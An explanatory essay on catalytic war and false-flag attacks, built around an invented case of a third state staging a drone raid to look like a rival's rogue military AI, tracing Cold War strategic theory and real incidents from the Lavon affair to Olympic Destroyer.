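# False-flag and catalytic attacks made to look like a rival's rogue AI

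## What is a catalytic war, and what does a false flag add to it?

A catalytic war is a war between two powers that a third party deliberately provokes. Western strategists were using the term by 1959, when they worried that a small nuclear state might set the United States and the Soviet Union against each other. A false flag is an act that its author disguises as someone else's; the phrase comes from ships that flew another country's flag to get close to their targets. A third party could combine the two by attacking one of two rivals and leaving evidence that implicates the other. Now that armed forces are giving artificial intelligence control of some of their weapons, that evidence could suggest that the rival's military AI attacked without orders, a possibility the Cold War strategists had little reason to consider.

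In an invented example, States A and B are rivals on either side of a narrow sea. A patrols its half with autonomous drones, which choose their own routes and, within limits, their own targets. One night a dozen drones arrive from the direction of A's coast and destroy one of the early-warning radars B uses to detect incoming missiles. They look like A's drones and mostly fly like them, except that a few circle aimlessly and one dives into an empty car park. A's other forces don't move, and its government says it did not order the attack. The drones actually belong to a third state, C, which would gain from a war between A and B and planned the raid to look as if A's drones had gone out of control.

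C is the catalyst, A is the framed state and B is the attacked state. An armed group or an AI system acting on its own could also play C's role. B faces the problem of attribution, which means deciding who is responsible for an attack and with what confidence. It will look for signatures, the observable traces that point to a particular attacker: the drones' hardware and code, their launch site and their behavior. If B blames A, that is misidentification, which means blaming the wrong party for a real attack.

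A rogue AI is an AI system that acts against, or without, the orders of those responsible for it. The term covers both a system that malfunctions and one that pursues a goal of its own. It does not cover A's drones if C has hijacked them, because they are following C's orders, but a raid using those drones is still a false flag.

### Kahn's definition and the origin of the term

The best-known definition comes from Herman Kahn, a nuclear strategist at the RAND Corporation. In an essay for *Arms Control*, a 1960 special issue of the journal *Daedalus*, he sorted the ways a nuclear war might begin into five groups: accident, a game of chicken in which neither side backs down, calculation, escalation from a smaller fight, and catalytic war. In a catalytic war, a third party would "deliberately start a war between the two major powers for reasons of its own".

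Kahn described two kinds of third party. An ambitious one ranks third, fourth or fifth in the world and wants the top two to destroy each other so that it moves up two places. A desperate one has a problem that only a bigger war can solve. Kahn imagined India losing a war against China and trying to get the United States to strike both China and Russia. He also imagined a hard-pressed China telling Moscow that it would attack the United States the next day, and that the Russians might as well join in because the Americans would strike them anyway.

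In that last case, China announces its plan to its ally and deceives nobody about who is attacking. Kahn's loosest definition does not require deception either. It covers any method by which a state uses military or diplomatic power to draw larger ones into a conflict. Kahn noted that by this definition the First World War would count as a catalytic war, with Serbia and Austria as the catalysts.

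The term was in print before Kahn used it. The bibliography in the same issue of Daedalus lists *The Rationale of Catalytic War*, a twenty-page monograph by the political scientist Arthur Lee Burns that Princeton's Center of International Studies published in 1959, a year before Kahn's essay and the first edition of his book *On Thermonuclear War*. Kahn describes the concept "as it is usually discussed", so it was evidently already in circulation. He may have learned of it through Princeton, since Knorr, the centre's associate director, wrote the foreword to that book, but the foreword shows only that the two men's circles were connected. Burns may also have taken the term from someone else. It was soon familiar enough for an academic journal to publish Kobe's *A theory of catalytic war* (1962).

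### The chemical comparison

In chemistry, a catalyst speeds up a reaction between other substances without being consumed. The political scientist James Johnson revived the idea of catalytic war in *'Catalytic nuclear war' in the age of artificial intelligence & autonomy* (2021). In an article for the Modern War Institute, a research centre at West Point, he explains the name by the same comparison, since the third party remains unscathed by the process it starts.

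A chemical catalyst lowers the barrier to a reaction, but it cannot make two substances react if they have no tendency to. A third party trying to start a war between two states likewise needs them to half expect a fight already. Donald Brennan, who edited the Daedalus issue, remarked that the United States needs no particular forces to deter an attack by Canada. If drones with Canadian markings blew up an American radar, American officials would presumably suspect almost anyone else first.

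But the catalyst stays unscathed only if nobody knows what it did. Serbia and Austria-Hungary acted openly, and the war killed a large share of Serbia's people and broke up Austria-Hungary. If a small state openly provokes two great powers, either can attack it. A false flag hides the state's role, which gives it some hope of surviving the war it starts.

A false flag also gives the attacked state someone to hit. Paul Doty, a chemist who wrote on the smaller powers for the same issue, feared that once many countries had nuclear weapons, "the attacked might not even know the attacker". An anonymous attack leaves B angry, without a target, and probably looking for the culprit. A false flag leads B to blame the wrong party, so B may stop looking.

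A forger may also need far less than a nuclear bomb. Brennan defined catalytic war as a major nuclear war started by a smaller power, and he thought a ban on nuclear tests could remove the danger by keeping the weapons from spreading. That would work only if the smaller power needed a nuclear weapon to start the war. C's drones carry ordinary explosives, and the nuclear weapons would come from the two rivals. Johnson's definition accordingly includes non-state groups as well as states, though he reserves the term for wars between nuclear powers. Many Cold War strategists doubted that any third party could start such a war.

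### Accidents, proxies, pretexts and false alarms

An accidental war is one that nobody sets out to start. In Daedalus, Kahn's list of possible accidents included mechanical failures, human error and "unauthorized behavior". He illustrated unauthorized behavior with Peter Bryant's thriller *Red Alert*, in which an American bomber general, secretly and incurably ill, gets around the safeguards and decides to settle the Soviet problem by himself. *Meteors, Mischief, and War*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, also recommended the book for its detailed account of how a war might start. Kahn also imagined an American submarine launching missiles at its own country by mistake. Moscow sees the explosions, does not know who fired the missiles and may decide that it is too dangerous to wait. Washington cannot be sure what Moscow has seen, so it may strike first.

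A real rogue AI attack would belong with these accidents, with the AI in the general's role. C's raid is an attempt at catalytic war made to look like an accident. Kahn thought all his accidents improbable, but he ranked the five groups roughly by likelihood, with accident first and catalytic war last. If B's analysts share that ranking, they already consider C's cover story more likely than the truth.

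In a proxy war, a power arms or pays someone else to fight its enemy, as the United States did in Afghanistan in the 1980s, and the enemy usually knows who is behind it. In a catalytic war, C need not favour either side, and the armies that fight take no orders from C and do not know about its plan. C may still hire proxies to stage the incident. In one of Johnson's scenarios for the Modern War Institute, a state pays hackers to feed one of two rivals a fake video in which the other's commanders plan a first strike.

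Governments also stage attacks on themselves. In August 1939, the night before Germany invaded Poland, German agents faked a Polish raid on a German radio station at Gleiwitz. The German government knew the truth and had already decided to fight, but it wanted a pretext to show others. C, by contrast, has to deceive the people who will decide on war and who would otherwise have stayed at peace. Outsiders may find it hard to tell the two kinds of attack apart. A could accuse B of destroying its own radar, and a neutral government would have to take the charge seriously for a while.

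Misidentification differs from a false alarm, in which no attack takes place. Kahn's example is a radar operator who mistakes a flock of geese for bombers. People can also create false alarms deliberately. In 2016 a website called AWD News falsely reported that Israel had threatened Pakistan with nuclear weapons, and Pakistan's defence minister reminded Israel on Twitter that Pakistan was a nuclear state too. Israel's defence ministry then debunked the story, as the Modern War Institute article recounts. An invented threat can collapse once its supposed author disowns it, but B's radar has actually been destroyed, and A's denial will not settle how that happened.

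### Three readings of the ruined radar

B can explain the raid in three ways: A ordered it, A's AI did it without orders, or somebody else staged it.

B's response depends on which explanation it believes. If A ordered the raid, B has to consider that missiles may follow, since an attacker might well blind a missile-warning radar shortly before firing. If A's AI ran wild, A owes B an explanation and compensation and should ground its fleet, but B still has to worry that the remaining drones share the fault. If a third party staged the raid, A is something like a fellow victim, and retaliating against A would serve the culprit's aim. B also cannot simply accept A's claim of a malfunction, because A might have ordered the raid and lied about it.

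In several respects, C would find it easier to make the raid look like the work of a runaway AI than like a deliberate attack by A. A deliberate attack needs a motive, so C would have to wait for a crisis in which A might plausibly strike, and then choose a target that A would want to destroy. A malfunction can happen on any night and hit anything, even a car park. Bryant had to give his general a fatal illness to make the plot believable, but a software fault is enough to explain a drone's attack.

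Suppose B's best intelligence about A comes from years of listening to A's military communications, and B finds no order to attack in them. This counts in A's favour if A's leaders are accused of planning the raid, but not if A's AI is accused of acting alone, because B would then expect to find no order.

A's denial does not help much either, because A would deny the raid whether or not it had ordered it. Even if B believes that A gave no order, B can still conclude that A's drones malfunctioned and carried out the raid, since a government in that position would truthfully say the same thing.

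The forger's biggest advantage is probably that A may be unsure of its own innocence. A's leaders know at once whether they ordered a raid, but not whether a dozen of their drones flew one without orders. To find out, A has to count its aircraft, collect the flight records and test the software, and a few drones lost at sea for ordinary reasons would make the result less clear. The submarine commander in Kahn's Daedalus essay could at least try to warn Washington about what had happened, but a drone with no crew may leave nobody to give a warning. If A honestly says that it is looking into the matter, B may take this as a partial confession, and a nervous A might even apologise for something it did not do.

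Suppose, too, that the forgery is perfect, so that the wreckage and flight paths look just as they would after a genuine malfunction. Then this evidence cannot help B tell a rogue AI from an impostor, because it is equally likely in either case (a likelihood ratio of 1). If B thought a malfunction ten times as likely as a staged raid before examining the evidence, it will still think so afterward. Real forgeries are rarely perfect, and B's chance of learning the truth depends on finding the traces that C got wrong.

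The disguise has a drawback for C, which wants a war, because an accident gives B less reason to fight than an act of aggression would. Kahn thought it very unlikely that an attack by a single bomber with a deranged pilot would start a war. C therefore needs B to hold A responsible for its machines, or to fear that more of them are coming.

### The double-sided attack

C could also strike both rivals and lead each to blame the other. For example, on the night of the raid, something resembling one of B's weapons could sink one of A's patrol ships. Johnson, in the Modern War Institute article, calls this a "double-sided catalytic attack" and thinks it plausible in cyberspace, where victims have trouble tracing intrusions. The idea seems to be as old as the term, since Burns already discussed catalytic war by "double deception" in his monograph. According to the Daedalus bibliography, he concluded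 that the danger would fall notably if the rivals had public access to each other's warning systems.

If C hits only B, A has no grievance and good reason to help with the investigation. If A has also lost a ship, it has an accusation of its own, and each government takes the other's denial as a lie. One of them may retaliate, and if the other responds, A and B will really be attacking each other, even though C started the exchange.

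For a staged rogue AI, though, the second attack makes C's deception somewhat less believable. If B's analysts put the chance of a serious drone malfunction on a given night at one in a thousand, the chance of two unrelated malfunctions on the same night is one in a million, and a third party starts to look like the simpler explanation. C can get round this by making the second attack look like a response to the first, as if A's drones had gone out of control and B's automated defences had fired back at the nearest ship, with no order from either government.

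## Why did many Cold War strategists doubt that a third party could start a war?

By the end of 1960, four countries had tested nuclear weapons: the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain and France. Strategists expected others to follow and called this the Nth country problem. A new nuclear power could use a bomb in its own conflicts or to provoke a war between the two superpowers. The security researcher Hayes (2018) writes in *Non-State Terrorism and Inadvertent Nuclear War* that American strategists of the 1950s mostly had China in mind.

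Nevil Shute's novel *On the Beach* popularized the fear that a third party could start a war. In it, Albania bombs Naples, an unknown attacker bombs Tel Aviv, Egypt bombs Washington, and the Americans retaliate against Russia. Thomas Schelling, a Harvard economist who had worked at RAND, retold this plot in *Meteors, Mischief, and War*, a 1960 essay in Air & Space Forces Magazine. He thought Shute had made the war too easy to start, because Russia and China already want to fight in the novel and almost any incident would be enough. Schelling wanted to know how a mysterious explosion could lead to war between two governments that would rather avoid one.

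### Kahn's doubts

Kahn gave two reasons in Daedalus for finding the ambitious catalyst implausible. The plan would be so dangerous for the country behind it that he could hardly imagine a government adopting it and carrying it out. He gave more weight to the second reason, which was that the superpowers would probably organise their forces to react slowly, with "a lot of stops in them" before anyone could order all-out war. A third party with enough weapons might still succeed if it tried hard enough. Kahn did not estimate the probability of such a war, but he thought it less likely than accidental war, and he doubted that the chance of accidental war was above one in ten a year.

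The danger to the catalyst matters less if the catalyst is desperate. Kahn imagined India losing a war with China, and he thought a country in that position was much more likely to act as a catalyst than the world's fourth-ranked power. The fourth-ranked power would be risking a great deal just to rise in rank. But a desperate country is also an obvious suspect. If a bomb of unknown origin hit an American base while India was pleading for American help, somebody in Washington would surely suspect India.

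India could also simply hope that its plight would bring the Americans in. This is close to a second meaning of "catalytic." Narang (2010), in *Posturing for Peace*, uses the word for a nuclear posture meant to draw in a protector, and says that Pakistan had one until 1998.

Two years after the Daedalus essay, Kahn (1962) paid more attention to untraceable attacks. In *Some Problems in the Near Future*, he imagined a country that loses two cities to missiles fired from submerged submarines like the American Polaris boats. If several countries own such submarines, the victim cannot tell which of them fired. If one of those countries is the obvious suspect, a third power can attack more safely, because the victim will probably look no further. This weakens Kahn's earlier argument about the danger to the catalyst, which assumed a fair chance of getting caught.

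Kahn also worried that private groups might start a war with suitcase bombs, and he thought the price of a nuclear weapon could fall to about $100,000. He described the opposite fraud too, in which a large power fakes a missile launch by a small country and uses it as an excuse to disarm that country by force. But he placed all of these scenarios in a future where nuclear weapons had spread widely, and he guessed that the world might have thirty or forty years before the system broke down.

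### Burns, Kobe and the catalyst's gamble

Burns concluded in 1959 that public access to each other's warning systems would make the rivals safer. If so, a third party trying to start a war must depend on neither rival knowing what the other can see. Suppose a missile hits B from the sea and A can read B's radar data. A learns that B has suffered a real attack and is not inventing a pretext, and it can compare the missile's track with the positions of its own submarines. A may then have evidence to support its denial.

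Kobe published a formal theory of catalytic war in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution* in 1962. According to Hayes, he drew up matrices, or tables of numbers, for each country, covering suspicion, retaliation, destruction, casualties and the utility of a catalytic war. Together they defined the outcome for each country. Their headings suggest that Kobe considered in turn whom the victim would suspect, whether it would retaliate, what the retaliation would destroy, and whether the result would be worth it to the country that started the war.

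Invented numbers can illustrate such a calculation. Suppose C secretly attacks B. There is an 80 percent chance that B blames A, a 10 percent chance that it blames C and a 10 percent chance that it blames nobody. Because A can hit back, B attacks A in only 25 percent of the cases in which it blames A. B has less to fear from C, so it retaliates in 90 percent of the cases in which it blames C.

C then has a 20 percent chance of getting its war (0.8 × 0.25) and a 9 percent chance of ruin (0.1 × 0.9). The gamble is worth taking only if ruin would be less than about 2.2 times as bad for C as the war would be good. It is a terrible gamble for an ambitious power, even though B blames the wrong country eight times out of ten, but it might not be for a power that faces ruin anyway.

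As this arithmetic would suggest, the fear of China subsided soon after it began testing nuclear weapons in the 1960s, because, Hayes writes, both superpowers could retaliate overwhelmingly. He adds that the fear had rested partly on doubts that China's leaders would act rationally. Hayes considers it highly irrational for any nuclear-armed state to launch a catalytic strike if its rivals can destroy it in return. That seems right as long as the attacker runs a real risk of exposure. If C's chance of being blamed were one in a thousand instead of one in ten, the size of B's arsenal would deter C much less.

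### Schelling on decisions and haste

Kobe's chain includes a step that the novelists tended to skip, the victim's decision to retaliate. Schelling based his argument on that step. He wrote in Air & Space Forces Magazine that wars result from decisions rather than accidents, though an accident can trigger a decision. He said the same of mischief, his word for what a catalyst does. Governments can therefore protect themselves if they can make the decision for war less tempting, even if they cannot prevent every accident or catch every mischief-maker.

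In calm times, a leader who considers attacking compares war with peace, but after a mysterious explosion, the leader compares starting a war now with a worse war that the other side may be about to start. Schelling described this comparison in words, and it can also be written as an inequality. Let F be the losses from attacking first, S the losses from being attacked first, and q the chance that the other side will attack if the leader waits. If peace brings no losses, waiting is better as long as q × S is smaller than F, or q is smaller than F/S.

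Suppose a country would lose 20 million people if it struck first and 100 million if it struck second. Striking first would look like the cautious choice once the country thought an attack was more than 20 percent likely. If the losses were 90 million and 100 million, that threshold would be 90 percent. A third party trying to start a war has to raise suspicion above the threshold, which depends mostly on how much striking first would reduce the country's losses.

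The other side makes the same calculation. If A knows that B is frightened, A has more reason to expect an attack, and B knows that too. Each may attack only because it expects the other to. In Daedalus, Kahn used Schelling's name for this, the "reciprocal fear of surprise attack", and pointed out that it can happen even if neither government miscalculates. Schelling found it hard to imagine how, without this urgency, anyone could stumble into full-scale war through an accident, a false alarm or somebody's mischief.

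Kahn's essay gives an example of forces that would create such urgency. American bombers stood at about fifty bases. If the Soviet Union secretly acquired 300 missiles, it could aim six at each base, and if each missile had an even chance of working, each base would have one chance in 64 of surviving. Kahn put the chance of losing all fifty at better than even. The correct figure is about 45 percent, but the chance that no more than one base would survive is roughly four in five. A president who might lose nearly every bomber in the first few minutes could hardly spend those minutes working out who fired.

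Schelling's remedy was to build forces that could survive a first strike: missiles in hardened silos, on mobile launchers and in submarines, and bombers that were always in the air. B gains little by striking first if A's forces can survive, and loses little by waiting if its own can. Once A knows that B can wait, A has less reason to panic too. Each side is then less suspicious to begin with and would need to become more suspicious before it attacked, so a third party would find it harder to start a war.

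He did not think better radar could do the same job. A force that must take off within fifteen minutes of a warning leaves its leaders to choose between starting a war over a false alarm and losing their weapons to a real attack. He also distinguished between forces prone to accidents and forces prone to accidental war. Keeping armed bombers in the air might well cause more accidents, but each would be less dangerous because nobody would have to react in a hurry. He also wanted observers and arrangements for both sides to stand down together, so that the rivals could reassure each other after an incident.

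Waiting also worsens the catalyst's odds. In the invented example, suppose B waits and its investigators find some of C's mistakes. The chance that B blames A falls to 40 percent, and the chance that it blames C rises to 50. B is also calmer, and attacks A in only 5 percent of the cases where it blames A. C's chance of getting its war drops from 20 percent to 2, while its chance of ruin rises from 9 percent to 45.

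But this argument holds only if B can learn the truth by waiting. Schelling's argument is mainly about fear, and a country may also go to war because it is angry or wants to deter the next attack. If B's forces can survive an attack, B has no reason to strike immediately, but it still may not know who destroyed its radar. If the evidence still points to A a month later, B may calmly retaliate against the wrong country. Schelling wrote of taking "a few minutes to check on the origin of accidents or mischief". A few minutes might be enough to see that no more missiles are coming, but finding out who sent the first one would probably take much longer.

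### Rowen and Ayson

The doubts had hardly changed a quarter of a century later. *Hawks, Doves, and Owls* (1985), a Harvard study of how a nuclear war might begin, included a chapter by Henry Rowen, a former president of RAND. The New York Review of Books reported that Rowen did not rate the risk of catalytic war highly, whether it came about through a third country's dispute or through terrorists. He thought the superpowers clearly shared an interest in staying out of such a war. By then the term also covered wars that nobody had planned, since a superpower can be drawn into a third country's dispute by accident.

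A common interest in peace is not enough, because in Schelling's model both governments may prefer peace and still attack. They must also be able to act on that interest, which usually means talking to each other. Paul Bracken, who wrote the book's chapter on accidents, thought that flocks of geese, failed computer chips and crazed officers could hardly start a war any more. He worried more about incidents at sea, in which someone sinks a ship or submarine after deciding too quickly that it is part of a larger attack. Kahn's stops were on the order for all-out war, and a captain who thinks a torpedo is coming may have few of them. Bracken wanted Washington and Moscow to have a continuous channel of communication.

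In 2010, Robert Ayson reopened the question by considering terrorists as the third party. As Hayes quotes him, Ayson thought it "just possible" that a terrorist attack, especially a nuclear one, could set off a chain of events that ended in a massive nuclear exchange between states. In Hayes's account, each nuclear state would respond to the attack partly according to how it expected the others to interpret its moves, and they might all interpret them differently. One government might ready its weapons as a precaution, a second might see this and ready its own, and with each round both would loosen the safeguards against using them. In Hayes's example, which is much like Kahn's submarine scenario, someone attacks an aircraft carrier group in waters that several navies use, and the victim takes aim at two countries because it cannot tell whose submarine was responsible.

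Hayes nevertheless prefers to call the terrorist attack a trigger, because a single bomb would not destroy a nuclear-armed state, other things would have to go wrong before a government used its own weapons, and the group would almost certainly be found and destroyed. He thinks such an attack might more readily lead to a non-nuclear war, especially if the group seemed to have a state behind it. Many Japanese, he writes, would first suspect Chosen Soren, an association of pro-North Korean residents of Japan. A group that wanted a war with North Korea could exploit that suspicion. The near-certainty of destruction, which made Kahn doubt that any government would try, may not deter a group whose members expect to die.

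### What a catalyst needs

A third party would find it easier to start a war between two rivals if one of them was a plausible culprit, both felt rushed to respond, they had little contact with each other, and the attack could not be traced to the third party.

During the Cold War, a third party had a fully plausible culprit to frame, because each superpower was the other's first suspect. Stephen Meyer, who wrote about Soviet thinking for the Harvard study, concluded that Soviet leaders believed the United States was committed to destroying their country. In 1985 they still feared a surprise nuclear attack.

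The pressure to act quickly was greatest early in the Cold War. Kahn recalled in Daedalus that in 1951 American bombers were kept at a few bases and needed hours to get into the air, so a handful of Soviet planes might have destroyed most of them. By 1985 both sides had nuclear weapons on land, in the air and at sea. Richard Betts, another contributor to the Harvard study, judged that even a successful surprise attack would carry a high risk of national suicide. Meyer added that the Soviet Union kept none of its strategic bombers on alert.

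Schelling's remedy seemed to be working, but missiles that survive an attack are of little use if nobody survives to order their launch. The New York Review of Books reviewed the Harvard study together with *The Button*, in which the journalist Daniel Ford described an American command system that depended heavily on commercial telephone networks and exposed relay stations. At the headquarters for North American air defence, a general picked up the direct line to the White House to show Ford how it worked, and nobody answered. John Steinbruner of the Brookings Institution told Ford that the command system was so vulnerable that American forces were "primed to go—massively". Bracken was much less worried about the system. If Ford and Steinbruner were right, some of the old pressure to launch quickly remained even after the missiles could survive an attack, because the command system might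 not.

Washington and Moscow had no direct line until 1963, the year after the Cuban missile crisis. During that crisis, by Hayes's account, an American radar in Florida combined a false missile track with a real Soviet satellite passing overhead, and the result looked like an incoming attack. No war followed, even though the two governments were tense, hurried and poorly connected. One lucky escape is weak evidence, but it fits Kahn's view that leaders who remain in control of events tend to draw back.

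An untraceable attack was much harder to carry out. Only five countries had tested a nuclear weapon by the end of 1964, so an unexplained nuclear explosion would have had very few suspects, and the superpowers could threaten all the others. Kahn's submarines could stay anonymous only if several navies were able to fire missiles from under water, and suitcase bombs at $100,000 never went on sale. A small power or a private group could have staged a conventional attack and denied it far more easily. But such an attack would have been unlikely to start a nuclear war, as Kahn doubted that even a lone bomber attacking Russia would start one.

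## What have real false-flag operations achieved, and what exposed them?

No third party is known to have started a war between two nuclear powers. But spies, hackers and at least one prisoner have made attacks or threats look like someone else's, and several fooled a government for a while. They used firebombs, telephones and stolen software, which are much easier to get than Kahn's submarines.

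### Attempts to move outside powers

In the summer of 1954, Israel's military intelligence service tried to convince Britain and the United States that Gamal Abdel Nasser had lost control of Egypt. Britain was negotiating to withdraw its troops from the Suez Canal, where Israel valued them as a buffer, and Israeli leaders feared that the United States would sell arms to Nasser's government. In Operation Susannah, which Weiss (2013) describes in *The Lavon Affair*, the service ordered a cell of Egyptian Jews to bomb Western and Egyptian buildings in Egypt, hoping that people would blame Nasser's domestic enemies. The Israeli Ministry of Defense, in *The Lavon affair*, names the intended culprits as the Muslim Brotherhood, Egyptian Communists, "unspecified malcontents" or "local nationalists", so the planners evidently did not mind which of them was blamed. The plan did not require anyone to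 think that Nasser had ordered the bombings, just as C does not need B to think that A's leaders ordered the drone raid.

The cell set off its first bomb in the Alexandria post office on 2 July. It then targeted American libraries in Alexandria and Cairo, followed by cinemas, a railway terminal and the central post office in Cairo, always when the buildings were likely to be empty. Less than four weeks after the first bomb, a firebomb went off in the pocket of a member, Philip Nathanson, as he approached a cinema. Somebody had warned the Egyptians, who already had a fire engine waiting outside. Suspicion fell on the cell's Israeli handler, Avraham Seidenberg, whom Israel later jailed for illegal contact with Egyptian intelligence. The members all knew one another, so the first arrest led to the others. Egypt tried them that winter and hanged two of them.

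An informer and a faulty bomb exposed the operation, and forensic work seems to have played little part. The operation also failed. That October, Britain signed an agreement to leave the canal, and Weiss finds it hard to see why anyone expected a handful of people to change British and American policy.

Israel's prime minister, Moshe Sharett, did not know about the operation until it fell apart. If Egypt had accused Israel in early July, Sharett could have denied it in good faith and been wrong. A's leaders face the same difficulty when someone asks about their drones. Even afterwards, the Israeli government could not establish who had given the order. A first committee could not decide whether it was the defence minister, Pinhas Lavon, or the head of military intelligence, Benjamin Gibli. A later inquiry concluded that somebody had forged the document that incriminated Lavon.

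The deception misled Israelis the longest. Sharett told parliament that the accused were victims of false charges, and the press compared Egypt to Nazi Germany. After the hangings, the public demanded revenge for what it took to be a show trial. That gave David Ben-Gurion, the new defence minister, the support he wanted for a raid on Gaza in February 1955, in which Israeli troops killed 39 Egyptians. Israel kept up the denial until 1975, when it let three of the saboteurs admit on television that they had acted on its orders.

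Weiss traces the consequences from there to a war. Nasser bought arms through the Soviet Union, the Americans and British withdrew their funding for his Aswan Dam, he nationalised the canal, and in 1956 Israel, Britain and France invaded. The first step may be weaker than it looks, since Weiss also reports that Ben-Gurion and his chief of staff already thought a war with Egypt was likely and better fought soon. If the operation did help cause a war, it did so in a way nobody had planned, through its failure and the cover-up.

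On 28 November 2008, a hoax caller posing as India's foreign minister, Pranab Mukherjee, phoned Pakistan's president, Asif Ali Zardari, and threatened war. Two days earlier, gunmen had begun a massacre in Mumbai that India blamed on militants based in Pakistan. Cockburn (2008) reported in *Pakistan on full military alert after hoax call* that Zardari's staff skipped the usual checks and nobody suspected a fake. Pakistan immediately sent armed aircraft to patrol over Islamabad and Rawalpindi and called its prime minister back from Lahore. Some senior officials spoke of moving troops from the Afghan border to the Indian one. According to a Reuters report carried by RFE/RL, the air force stayed on its highest alert for 24 hours.

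It took many hours to establish the truth, a delay Cockburn blamed on how little the two governments were talking to each other. Eventually the American secretary of state, Condoleezza Rice, telephoned the real Mukherjee in the middle of the night to ask why he was threatening war, and he said he had never called Zardari. NDTV's *Post 26/11, Condoleezza panicked when she couldn't reach Pranab* summarises the account in Rice's memoirs, in which she could not reach him at first and began to fear that he was avoiding her. When he rang back, he said he was in his constituency and asked whether he would be outside Delhi if India were about to launch a war. His location was better evidence than a bare denial, because a minister about to start a war would probably not be out campaigning.

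A year later, Dawn's *Jailed militant's hoax calls drove India, Pakistan to brink of war* cited investigators who identified the caller as Omar Saeed Sheikh, a militant whom Pakistan had arrested in 2002 for the murder of the American journalist Daniel Pearl. He had made the calls from a jail in Hyderabad, in southern Pakistan, on a secret mobile phone with a British SIM card. Sheikh first rang Mukherjee's office and said he was Zardari. Indian officials began checking his identity and told him that the minister would call back. He then posed as Mukherjee in calls to Zardari and, after him, the army chief. He also tried to reach Rice, but American security checks stopped him. He therefore seems to have tried to deceive both India and Pakistan, but of the three governments he called, only Pakistan's put him through.

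According to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *India dismisses hoax call claim* (2008), Pakistan's information minister insisted that the threat came from "a verified official phone number" of the Indian foreign ministry, and Indian officials replied that someone could have manipulated the number. The investigators concluded that the ministry really had called Pakistan, to check on the man claiming to be Zardari. If they were right, Pakistan's best evidence against India came from that call.

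Parts of this story remain doubtful. Pakistan's military spokesman did not believe that the army chief had taken such a call. The investigators supposedly had their answer within hours, and intelligence agents raided the jail the next morning, yet the information minister was still defending the Indian number more than a week later. According to Rice's memoirs, Mukherjee told her that the scare arose because Pakistan's foreign minister had misunderstood some stern words in a genuine conversation. Bisaria, in *Pakistan foreign minister was in Delhi on 26/11*, confirms that Mukherjee made an angry call on 27 November, telling his Pakistani counterpart, who was visiting India, to leave the country. Both calls may have alarmed Pakistan, and it is hard to say how much of the alert Sheikh caused.

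The genuine anger probably made the fake call more believable. Bisaria writes that India's top diplomat, Shivshankar Menon, proposed a cruise missile strike on the headquarters of the group behind the massacre. Mukherjee thanked his officials and ended the meeting. So the caller threatened something that the Indian government had at least heard proposed. Dawn's investigators thought the caller wanted to raise tension, while Bisaria allows that he may have been bored. Rice went to both capitals to calm things down. Pakistan suspended the jail's superintendent, moved Sheikh to a safer prison and marked the file secret.

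The false story in 2016 of an Israeli nuclear threat was a far cruder imitation. The Modern War Institute article presents it as a modern form of the catalytic danger. AWD News published the story on 20 December, next to an article headlined "Clinton is staging a military coup against Trump", as Aaj English TV reported. The false story's headline quoted Israel's defence minister, but its text attributed the threat to Moshe Yaalon, who had left that post in May. Pakistan's defence minister responded in a tweet on 23 December and Israel denied the story the next day, according to Dunya News' *Khawaja Asif makes nuclear threat against Israel*. The Pakistani minister later deleted his tweet, as NTI's *Fake News, Real Consequences* notes.

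It is unclear whether AWD News wanted to provoke a quarrel or just attract readers. Pakistan and Israel were not in a crisis and share no border, so a day's delay did little harm. NTI raises the possibility of a similar mistake during a diplomatic crisis. The call to Zardari came close to such a case, and its victim reacted with much more than a tweet.

The faked raid at Gleiwitz and the shelling of Mainila, a Soviet village near the Finnish border, were only pretexts for invasions already prepared. Exposure would have done little more than embarrass the attackers. On 26 November 1939 the Soviet government announced that Finnish artillery had killed four of its soldiers at Mainila. Finland denied it and proposed a joint investigation, but the Soviet government refused and invaded four days after the incident. Most historians think Soviet guns fired the shells. The details of Gleiwitz came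 out after the war, when one of the SS men who took part described the raid at Nuremberg.

### Copied code and stolen tools

An impostor on a computer network can copy another group's code, issue a statement in that group's name or route an attack through its country. Maurer (2017) notes in *When States Pretend to Be Terrorists or Hacktivists in Cyberspace* that the international law against fighting in another country's uniform applies only in armed conflict, and most cyberattacks happen outside it.

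In April 2015, hackers calling themselves the CyberCaliphate took the French broadcaster TV5Monde off the air for 18 hours and put jihadist propaganda on its website and social media accounts. The French government spoke of a "terrorist attack", according to The Independent's *TV5Monde hack*. Infosecurity Magazine's *TVMonde Attack Linked to Russian Hackers, Not ISIS* reports that the station's director-general later said it had been a couple of hours from losing everything for good. The disguise was little more than a name and some slogans, but it suited the moment. France was fighting Islamic State in Iraq, and the hackers' messages protested against that, so the government could blame the group without naming a new enemy or changing its policy.

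Investigators from France's cybersecurity agency found that the intruders had been moving through the station's systems since January. They had sent the attack through computers in Brazil. American experts told the magazine L'Express that the hackers had typed the code on a Cyrillic keyboard, always during office hours in Moscow. By June, Islamist militants were no longer the main lead, according to a judicial source cited in The Moscow Times' *France 'Probing' Russian Involvement After TV Channel Hacked* (2015). Investigators now suspected APT28, a Russian group that had earlier tried to hack the White House.

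The keyboard and the office hours are weak evidence on their own. Maurer points out that a sophisticated attacker could employ people who use another language's keyboard and have them work in the time zone of the country it wants to frame. The French also had evidence from APT28's known history of targets and methods, but an investigator who relied only on the keyboard and working hours could be fooled by a more careful false flag.

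France took ten years to formally accuse Russia. The French Foreign Ministry's *Attribution of cyber attacks on France to the Russian military intelligence service* (2025) attributes the sabotage to the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency, which it says used APT28. According to Global Voices' *France accuses Russia of cyberattacks on public services, private companies, and media* (2025), this was the first time Paris had accused Moscow based on its own intelligence. The aim of the attack is still uncertain. The Independent noted that France had recently refused to deliver two warships to Russia, but that would better explain why Russia attacked France than why it posed as Islamic State.

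The hackers who attacked the Winter Olympics in Pyeongchang in February 2018 put more work into their disguise. Their program, Olympic Destroyer, temporarily disabled computer systems before the opening ceremony, according to Kaspersky's *The Olympic False Flag* (2018). Its file-wiping component seemed to come from Lazarus, a hacking group linked to North Korea.

The analysis on Securelist, the research site of the Russian security company Kaspersky, shows how the forgery worked. Microsoft's standard tools for building Windows programs add a small hidden record to each program, listing the tools and versions used to make its parts. Analysts call this record the Rich header. The header in the Olympic wiper was identical to the one in an earlier Lazarus program. If the header was genuine, the same people had probably built both programs on the same kind of system.

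Kaspersky's researchers compared the header with the rest of the program and found that someone had copied the header from Lazarus. The header indicated that the program was built with Visual Studio 6, a tool from the late 1990s. But the program referred to a Windows component that did not exist when that tool came out, and it began with startup code that only the 2010 version produces. When the researchers built an almost identical program with the 2010 version, they got a completely different header.

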